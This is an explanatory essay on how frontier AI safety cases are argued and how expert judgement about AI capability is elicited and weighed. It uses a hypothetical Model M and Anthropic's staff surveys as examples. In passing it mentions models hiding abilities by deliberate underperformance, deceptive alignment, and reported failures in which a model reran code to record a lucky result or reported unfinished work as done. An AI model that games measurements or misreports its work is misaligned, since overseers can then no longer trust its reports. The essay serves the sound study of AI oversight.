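Each step needs a warrant, a stated reason why it is valid. The warrant for the seven-day claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. If they take two, three and two days, but staff wait a day for a meeting after the first, the developer misses the limit even though all three smaller claims are true. The substitution also needs a warrant, which is more doubtful because AI might make attacks spread faster than any in the historical record.

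A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine part of the argument if it were true. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, illustrated here with Model M. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a demonstration that release 2.1 can complete 40 of the 60 tasks. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a finding that the graders knew which results came from the model. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as a finding that the 60 tasks are unlike the rest of the job.

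The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, describes as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. In GSN, safety case writers break goals into sub-goals until they can support each one with a "solution", a reference to evidence. They can also record the strategy behind each breakdown. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, researchers at York first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. They developed GSN because engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The choice of notation matters less than whether writers state their warrants, since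 both notations allow them to leave warrants out.

### Model M as a tree

In CAE, the detailed Model M statement looks roughly like this:

- **Top claim:** Until 1 September, Model M release 2.1 cannot do the work of an entry-level AI researcher when the company's staff use it with the standard tools and up to $500 of computing time per task.
  - **Substitution:** Under these conditions, nobody will get the model to a score of 30 on the 60 sampled tasks. *Warrant:* the 60 tasks represent the job, and a system that fails more than half of them cannot do it.
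    - **Decomposition:** This follows from the three claims below. *Warrant:* there is no other way for the score to reach 30.
      - The model scores far below 30 in normal use. *Evidence:* graders accepted 11 of its results. *Warrant:* the graders can recognise acceptable research.
      - Better prompts and tools will not raise the score to 30 before September. *Evidence:* four weeks of work by a separate team raised it to 16. *Warrant:* nobody on the staff will find much better methods by then.
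      - The model is not hiding the ability. *Evidence:* the score did not jump after further training on good work. *Warrant:* this training would have exposed a hidden ability.

The original statement contained all of this evidence but few of the warrants. It defined the work of a junior researcher as the 60 tasks, which made the most doubtful step in the argument true by definition.

Expert judgement enters the tree in at least four places. Before the tree was drawn, somebody chose a threat model (an account of how the system could lead to harm) and decided to watch for the ability to automate junior research. A different expert might worry more about a model that makes senior researchers ten times faster but never replaces a junior one.

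Drawing tasks at random prevents testers from picking ones that the model will fail, but the testers still choose the pool to draw from.

Interpreting the results takes judgement, as grading does. The rise from 11 to 16 might mean that four weeks of hard work achieved little and few gains are left to find, or that a small team improved the score by almost half in a month and could do so again by September.

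The last judgement is whether the decomposition is complete. Its warrant is that there is no other route to 30, and no test can establish this. One possible route is for staff to run the model on the same task many times within the $500 limit and keep the best result. An expert has to think of such routes and decide when to stop looking.

Listing the judgements separately also helps the company decide who should answer for each. A manager of junior researchers is better placed to defend the choice of tasks than a specialist in hidden abilities, and the head of capability testing may not have first-hand knowledge of either subject.

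One missing warrant can undermine the top claim even if every test result is correct. Suppose the company gives first-year researchers written tasks only for projects that last several days, but they spend most of their week on small jobs that nobody records, such as restarting failed experiments, correcting code and checking data. Suppose also that Model M could do nearly all of those small jobs well. The scores of 11, 16 and 47 would still be correct, but the model could already do most of a junior researcher's work. More tests on the same 60 tasks would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who saw the warrant that these tasks "represent the job" could find the problem by asking a first-year researcher for a one-week work diary.

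### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of building these trees. In many safety cases, the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. The paper recommends making each step deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the warrant are true. People who can't yet make a step deductive can insert a placeholder to mark that something is missing, and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

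Authors can make almost any step deductive by adding a strong enough warrant, such as "there is no other way for the score to reach 30". This moves the uncertainty into a sentence that a reviewer can challenge, but does not reduce it.

Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the claim needs to be that it passed N in a row and that nobody observed any other failures. Model M's score of 11 has a similar weakness, because a capable model that was deliberately underperforming could get the same score. The further training was meant to distinguish such a model from a weak one. Probabilities can express how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite, although Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend a rougher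 assessment in words.

Some warrants recur in many safety cases. For example, anyone who relies on software tests has to show that the test procedure and the method for judging results were sound, and that the tested software is the software people will use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing the theory behind such a warrant separately, so that specialists can review it and other teams can reuse it. Each team then only has to show that the theory fits its system and that it applied the theory properly. In AI, an accepted theory of when further training exposes a hidden ability would help every developer that makes an inability argument.

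A finished safety case should meet the standard of indefeasible confidence. The people who prepare it must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. They may leave residual doubts if they have examined each one and decided to accept it.

The people building a safety case examine it in three ways. The positive view is the argument tree, which shows why the evidence supports the top claim. In the negative view, they search for defeaters and try to resolve each one, either by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. A separate team may help by building a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough for the counter-case to succeed. The residual view covers the doubts that remain, and someone has to judge whether they are acceptable for the decision being made.

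The Model M statement contains two doubts of about the same length, but the second is harder to accept. The first is that no task took a person longer than two weeks. The company could add longer tasks or limit the top claim to shorter work. It might also reasonably accept the doubt, since a model that fails at short projects is unlikely to succeed at long ones. The second is that the check for hidden ability could miss a model that resists the extra training. All of the model's scores could then be misleading at once, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept this doubt without other evidence that the model was not holding back. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many doubts, or "defeaters", have been resolved out of the total, which would give these two equal weight.

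Assurance 2.0 still depends on experts to judge which doubts are credible, and they may miss some because they understand frontier AI poorly. It also lacks a long record of use. Barrett and colleagues, who chose it for their own work, cite interviews with 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

### Arguments over structured safety cases

Buhl and colleagues favour structured safety cases mainly because they make hidden assumptions visible and suit a field that changes quickly. Regulators do not yet know which precise rules would make frontier AI safe, and any they wrote might soon be out of date. With safety cases, developers choose their own methods and have to justify them, so the work falls to the people with the most information. But public scrutiny is harder if the case is long, technical or partly secret, and reviewers have to use their own judgement,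 so they may pass a bad case.

The evidence that safety cases make systems safer is limited. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note that most practitioners think the method works. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who themselves work on safety cases, write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that very little research has evaluated the practice as a whole.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, thinks safety cases may do harm. She was a consultant to the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the solution to the industry's problems. After reading everything she could find about them, she argued against making them the basis of American regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she summarised her main objection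 as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. She argued that it affects reviewers as well as authors, and that US regulators lack the experts and money to evaluate a different argument for every system.

Leveson would rather have prescriptive rules based on past experience. She argues that a company that has to follow a set process cannot ignore negative evidence or select which information to give the regulator. This is a serious criticism of the Model M case, whose authors chose the pool of tasks, the passing mark and the expiry date. If an outside body had fixed these in advance, the company would have had fewer ways to favour itself.

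The most detailed reply is Peter Wilkinson's *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He worked on Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster and later helped set up Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending systems he had helped to build. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim and says published North Sea data do not support it. He also thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the British offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so rigorously before writing a safety case. However, the 2003 review concerned perceived benefits, and Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that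 rigorous studies are scarce.

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and proposes to counter it with a well-paid, high-status regulator that challenges each case rigorously. He says rules and safety cases can be used together, as they are offshore. In his view, rules alone work best for similar systems under one operator, such as the American nuclear submarines Leveson had used as a comparison, and offshore rigs and platforms vary too much in design and ownership for that approach.

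Frontier AI resembles the oil platforms in this respect, but it changes faster and has little of the past experience on which Leveson would base her rules. However, Feakins and colleagues point out that it also lacks the established regulations and standards of other industries, so Wilkinson's remedy for confirmation bias is largely missing too. A sensible compromise is to prescribe the parts that people understand well, such as who draws the test tasks and who grades them, and let the developer argue for the rest. Buhl and colleagues likewise suggest specific rules for the risks that regulators understand better.

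Bloomfield and Rushby designed the search for defeaters partly as a defence against confirmation bias, because outside reviewers tend to arrive late and only occasionally. Hawkins intends his method to counter the same bias, as well as the habits of writing the case after the system is finished and treating it as paperwork. These methods can make the people writing a safety case look for problems, but those people still decide when they have looked hard enough.

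Feakins and colleagues accept safety cases but object that AI researchers mostly write them for finished models. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument for its safety.

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists potential sources of harm and the events that could cause it. They try to remove each hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain, and log who has to do what. Finally, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the owner must reduce the risk until any further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues apply this to a model that learned about biological and chemical weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all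 of this material from the data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect, and makes someone responsible for the remaining risk.

The Model M tree contains none of this. It starts from an ability but doesn't include the harm that would follow if the model had it, or what the company did during training to limit that harm. The signature of the head of capability testing also doesn't make anyone responsible for the one-in-twenty chance that the claim is wrong.

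The criticism is partly a matter of degree, since Buhl and colleagues do recommend sketching the case during development and updating it after release, for example when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the treatment too brief. Their own illustrative GSN case shows how hard their standard is to meet. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the argument covers only two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. A full case would need to justify the claim that nothing else, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, could have a catastrophic impact.

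Other sceptics doubt that anyone can make a rigorous case for the most dangerous systems, however good the method. Clymer, whose work helped to start the field, believes that companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse. He does not expect them to do so for AI far beyond human ability for at least five years, because researchers disagree about how to justify its safety and cannot learn from repeated catastrophic failures. Greenblatt doubts that companies could write high-assurance cases if such systems arrive within about four years, since they would need far better cybersecurity and protection against scheming. He also doubts that a company would slow down voluntarily if it could not make its case. High confidence is hard to reach even for a small argument. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in an argument fragment with seven parts required 99.3%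 confidence in each part.

Clymer still thinks that attempting a safety case is useful, mostly because it clarifies researchers' thinking. It made him take seriously the failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people use a system. Greenblatt expects safety cases to make researchers' thinking less clear, and would rather have companies report evidence about risks. Publishing the unresolved defeaters along with the tree would make the two views easier to reconcile, because a case that fails for stated reasons is also a report of danger. Better notation cannot ensure that the developer acts on that report.

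A more recent worry is that a good safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Writing one used to require understanding, but developers now work under time pressure and can have AI generate a coherent document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the decision-maker also write a small assurance case whose top claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. To support this claim, they would have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how they have framed it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

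For Model M, an assessor might ask the chief executive what would happen to the top claim if the company doubled the $500 spending limit. An executive who had read only the conclusion would struggle to answer, but one who understood the tree would know that the scores would no longer apply. The researchers devised similar tests for a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker.

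## How expert judgement is collected and scored

A safety case sets out the expert judgements it relies on, but does not show whether they are reliable. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have dealt with the same problem for decades by using expert elicitation, a set of procedures for collecting opinions so that outsiders can check them. A good procedure records the exact question, the answer each expert gave before hearing the others', their reasons, and how well they did on questions with known answers.

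### From opinion to record

If a company asks its staff whether Model M is "as good as a junior researcher", people with the same view of the model may give opposite answers, because the phrase is as vague as the original attestation. A common test of a question is whether someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A question that passes is "Will graders accept 30 or more of release 2.1's results on the 60 tasks before 1 September, with the standard tools and up to $500 of computing time per task?" Experts should also answer with a probability, since people interpret words such as "unlikely" as different odds.

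Respondents can misread a question even in a professionally run survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions about AI from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments). In one question, panellists were asked to estimate what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably given the chance of each outcome instead. Someone who is 70% sure that progress will be slow, and who trusts the panel to recognise it, should think it most likely that nearly everyone will choose "slow", rather than that 70% will. The LEAP team corrected the wording but maintained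 that the main findings stood.

The choice of experts can largely determine the answer. A panel on Model M needs people who know the model and people who know the job. It also needs people from different employers, because five colleagues who learned about the model from the same internal demonstration will tend to make the same mistakes. Before seeing any answers, the organisers should write down how they chose the experts. They should also record who stands to gain from the result.

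Experts should answer privately before they discuss the question. In a meeting, people drift towards the first number they hear, and junior staff defer to senior staff. Private answers also preserve the spread of opinion. If four experts say 5% and one says 60%, the average is 16%, but readers should be able to distinguish this from five experts all saying 16%.

Written reasons help to explain such a gap, since they can show whether the expert at 60% misread the question or knows something the others don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of reasons from LEAP. It also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. A developer that consulted one expert on questions like these would miss roughly half of the uncertainty, even if that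 expert described their own doubts perfectly.

### Delphi and SHELF

In the Delphi method, experts separately answer a questionnaire from a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. The experts may then revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds, and the facilitator reports the final median and spread. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. In an early study, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last.

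Nobody learned the correct number, so the study showed that the experts' estimates converged but not that they became more accurate. Anonymity removes pressure from superiors, but experts can still move their estimates towards the median because they dislike being outliers.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts meet as a group. The experts first read a shared file of evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each then privately writes down a plausible range for the unknown quantity, a median, and usually the points that divide the range into four equally likely parts. A facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group, who discuss why they differ. Finally, the experts agree on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after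 hearing the whole discussion. Experts can therefore accept the group's curve even if it doesn't match their own opinion.

SHELF suits questions that experts may interpret differently, as staff in the Model M example might mean different things by "the work" of a researcher. But a persuasive expert can sway the group, and the agreed curve may hide a doubt that only one person took seriously. That doubt may be the most useful information for a safety decision, so the record should include the private answers alongside the agreed one.

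Neither method by itself tests whether the experts are good at this kind of judgement.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at TU Delft in the Netherlands, developed the Classical Model, a method for evaluating experts' performance when combining their estimates of uncertain quantities. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known way of doing this. Each expert answers the questions the organiser wants answered and a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For Model M, the test questions could be about older models' unpublished scores.

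The expert answers each question with three numbers, called quantiles. They think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. An expert who is asked how many of the 60 tasks an older release completed might say 4, 9 and 18. The three numbers create four intervals, and over many questions the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

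TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores* gives the formula that compares these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, over *N* test questions:

> Calibration score = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The sum is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones, and grows as they diverge. The chi-square distribution describes roughly how large the whole quantity would get by chance if the expert's quantiles were right. It has three degrees of freedom because any three of the shares determine the fourth.

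With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals, giving a sum of zero and a score of 1. If the true values instead fall 6, 4, 4 and 6, the observed shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sum is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.751. Multiplying by 40 gives 30.03. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds this value, which is about 1.4 in a million. The table adds two cases in between.

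| True values in each interval | What the expert did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Ranges were about right | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges were too wide | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | Ranges were somewhat too narrow | 0.10 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | Ranges were far too narrow | 0.0000014 |

The score measures how surprising the results would be if the expert were well calibrated, not the probability that the expert is well calibrated. It also depends on the number of questions. If the true values for ten questions fell 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the four ranges, the shares would be the same as in the last row, but the score would be about 0.002, because ten questions give weaker evidence of overconfidence. Scores are therefore comparable only between experts who answered the same number of questions.

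An expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. It uses a similar sum, but compares the expert's 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% with the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers, and then averages over the questions. If every answer could lie between 0 and 100, an expert who always says 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, while one who always says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

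An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. If the cautious expert has a calibration score of 1 and the bold one has 0.10, their products are 0.23 and 0.12, so the cautious expert gets 65% of the weight and the bold one 35%. If the true values instead fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 across the bold expert's four intervals, that expert gets less than one part in 100,000 of the weight. Narrow ranges can therefore help to separate experts with similar calibration, but cannot make up for bad calibration. The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

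The evidence for performance weights is decent but depends on how one tests them. Colson and Cooke studied 33 professional applications from 2006 to 2015. When they scored performance weights and equal weights on the same questions used to set the performance weights, which is an easy test, performance weights did better in all but one application. When they held some questions back, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of calibration and information. But performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, and their advantage came from narrower ranges. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

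The result can also depend on the scoring rule. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five rules on 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies that had used Cooke's method, and found that the rules behaved differently. Victoria Hemming and her co-authors tried performance weights on ecological questions and found that the weights can improve a panel's estimates, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They think the main benefit comes from checking whether the final combined estimate represents the uncertainty well, whichever weights produced it.

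Weighting experts by their scores on test questions is harder to justify for AI, because the test questions have to resemble the real one, and for the most important questions no such test questions exist. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model is hiding an ability, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to test experts on. Weighting could also lead a panel to ignore the one member who thought of a new way for the system to fail but gave ranges that were too narrow. It would be safer to weight the experts' numbers but answer every expert's objections.

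### Anthropic's staff surveys

When its automated tests became too easy, Anthropic turned to its staff to judge whether a model had crossed its old junior-researcher threshold. Scores below the tests' cutoffs showed that a model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, but Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those cutoffs by November 2025.

In the model's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 technical staff, recruited mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, and Anthropic then asked them directly whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The company would rule out this ability if fewer than half said yes and the group's median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None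 said yes, although two called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, and the median estimate was a doubling of productivity. The rule was lenient, because Anthropic could still have ruled the ability out if eight of the 18 had said yes.

For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff, this time including people in general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software, the model would have a better than even chance of being a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

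Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five either had been judging a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic had set no passing rule beforehand, and it reported as its main result that 0 of 16 thought the model could become a replacement within three months.

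Asking experts what they meant is good practice and is part of SHELF, but Anthropic asked only those who had given worrying answers. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, and a clarifying conversation might have led them to give a more worrying answer.

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, found more problems when Anthropic shared the survey questions with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been unanimous even if all 16 had put the chance at 45%. The survey stated that the answers would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". One of the five staff whom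 Anthropic contacted had never directly said that the model fell short. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

METR also wanted a larger sample. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of the staff, and all of them had really said no, up to about 17% of the staff could plausibly have said yes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but he criticized its use of a staff survey and thought its system for deciding had broken down.

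The next survey, in April 2026, covered Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work. In the first survey, five people had also initially given the model it covered at least an even chance, but the result became a unanimous no after Anthropic talked to the respondents. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall again if it followed up, but it did not do so this time.

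By then the answer mattered less, because Anthropic had moved to its newer and much higher threshold for automated research. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. The main reason it gave was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. This was the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic called it informed, but admitted it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

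The company published examples of failures to give readers some idea of that basis. In one, the model was supposed to make a program run faster. After it finished, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported no survey about replacing researchers. Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use, this time drawing its examples from 886 uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. Anthropic also cited unpublished internal measures of research speed and a capability index based on many benchmarks, on which Mythos 5 improved about as fast as the existing trend predicted. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it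 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the model's limits.

This evidence is more informative than a simple vote, and readers can dispute the examples. But Anthropic didn't report how often its human researchers make similar mistakes, so readers can't tell from the counts how far the model falls short of them. Staff also gave no probabilities that could be scored later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, reports that the assessment still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with "noticeably less conviction".

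Small changes would have made the surveys more useful. Anthropic could have let staff give any percentage, as METR recommended, and followed up with everyone or with a random few from each side. It could also have asked staff to predict outcomes that would soon be known, such as the next model's results on a set of real research tasks, so that after a few releases it would know whose predictions to trust.

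### Expert panels in risk models

Biological risk is harder to judge from daily use, so developers bring in specialists. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists question Opus 4.6 about every stage of making a biological weapon, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. They generally agreed that the model sped up research but could not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic combined their findings with quantitative risk modelling and estimated that the model was below the company's next threshold. Anthropic did not report individual ratings, so readers cannot tell how strongly the specialists agreed.

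Experts also help to set the thresholds. In one trial, biologists used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to cross. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but it might for a later model. A developer that changes a threshold after consulting experts should publish their reasons.

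SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used experts more formally. In 2025 its researchers built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts in a Delphi study, along with AI systems simulating experts, estimated these quantities for a given score on a hacking benchmark, and the researchers combined the estimates by simulation. A reader can trace a risk figure back to a particular opinion, but this does not show that the opinion is right, and simulated experts may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model they run on.

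Expert risk estimates can go out of date. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect an AI system to do this before 2030, but the institute and the test's makers found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already had. The 1.5% estimate might still be reasonable, but it already applied.

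### How accurate experts have been about AI

The institute's largest test of forecasters gave a similar result. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months predicting catastrophic risks and nearer-term developments, sharing their reasons and revising their answers. They finished at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. AI systems did much better than expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Experts had given these results a 21%, 25% and 44% chance respectively, and superforecasters only 9%, 7% and 20%. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts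 had expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, which suggests that knowledge of AI helped. But the questions were few, related, and from one period of rapid progress, so the mistakes on them are weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes would be.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined AI forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. They did better than chance but considerably worse than Metaculus forecasters usually do on questions that ask for a quantity.

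People can misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones may not cause the same slowdown. METR cites the trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff could accurately judge how much a model helps them.

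These errors are in different directions, so nobody can correct the Model M estimate by adding a fixed amount. If the experts are forecasting a score on a well-defined set of tasks, their record suggests that their estimate of a one-in-twenty chance of the model reaching 30 by September may be too low. If they are judging from experience how useful the model is in their daily work, they may be overrating it.

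LEAP should eventually provide better evidence because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first wave in which panelists were asked to update an answer from the initial wave. They were also asked about near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and those forecasts can be checked much sooner than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

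Even a good record on near-term questions may not settle the disagreements that matter most. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who did well on the resolved questions were about as worried about long-term catastrophe as those who did badly.

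## How much an expert's word should count

A board member or regulator who reads the Model M statement can rarely wait for its signers to build a better track record, so they have to decide now how much the signatures should change their mind. One approach is to treat the sign-off as evidence, like a test result, and ask how likely the experts would have been to sign if the model were too capable.

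### A sign-off as evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a sign-off, it is the chance that the experts sign if the model is below the threshold, divided by the chance that they sign if the model is not.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident, before hearing from the experts, that Model M is below the threshold. Suppose also that the experts would sign off 95% of the time if the model is below the threshold and 60% of the time if it is not, perhaps because their tests miss some abilities. A sign-off is then about 1.6 times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one that is not (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60). Among 1,000 models in the same position, the experts would sign off on 760 of the 800 that are below the threshold and on 120 of the 200 that are not. Of the 880 models with a sign-off,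 760 are below the threshold, so a sign-off should raise the reader's confidence to about 86%.

If the experts signed off on only 10% of the models that were too capable, they would wrongly pass 20 instead of 120. The reader's confidence would then rise to 760 out of 780, or about 97%, even though the experts would be no better at recognising weak models.

These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to know, especially the second. Measuring it would require a record of how often the experts had passed models that had crossed the threshold, covering many such models, and nobody has one. A company could get a rough idea by presenting its first-year researchers' work as a model's and seeing whether the experts still concluded that the "model" could not do the job. This would work only for experts who judge from written results, because those who use the model every day would notice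 the switch.

Readers can often tell that a procedure makes the ratio small, even without a number. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had a single answer for all probabilities under 50%, so it did little to distinguish a safe model from a borderline one.

Experts who sign easily give stronger evidence when they refuse than when they sign. With the first set of figures, they refuse 5% of the time if the model is below the threshold and 40% if it is not, so a refusal should cut the reader's confidence that the model is below the threshold from 80% to 33%. This is another reason to take an expert's general unease more seriously than general reassurance from the same expert.

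However, the public may never hear about a refusal. Suppose the company asks three teams, each with the 95% and 60% rates, to assess the model independently, and publishes any sign-off it gets. At least one team will almost certainly sign if the model is below the threshold, but the chance is still 94% if it is not. A reader who knew this would raise their confidence that the model is below the threshold only from 80% to 81% after seeing a sign-off. An attestation should therefore state how many experts the company asked and what the others answered.

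### Three signatures on the same evidence

Likelihood ratios are easiest to combine when confidence is expressed as odds. Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 1.58 gives 6.3 to 1, the same 86% as before. If three experts sign independently, the reader multiplies by 1.58 three times and gets about 16 to 1, or 94%, so three weak sign-offs can raise confidence nearly as much as one strong one.

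Expert attestations are independent only if, once someone knows whether the model is below the threshold, learning that one expert signed doesn't help them predict whether another will. Experts might come close to this if they have different data, methods and employers, but not if they read the same test report, because a flaw in the report would mislead them all.

Suppose that after the first expert signs, each of the other two signs 99% of the time if the model is below the threshold and 97% of the time if it is not. Their two signatures together raise the reader's confidence that the model is below the threshold from 86.4% to 86.8%.

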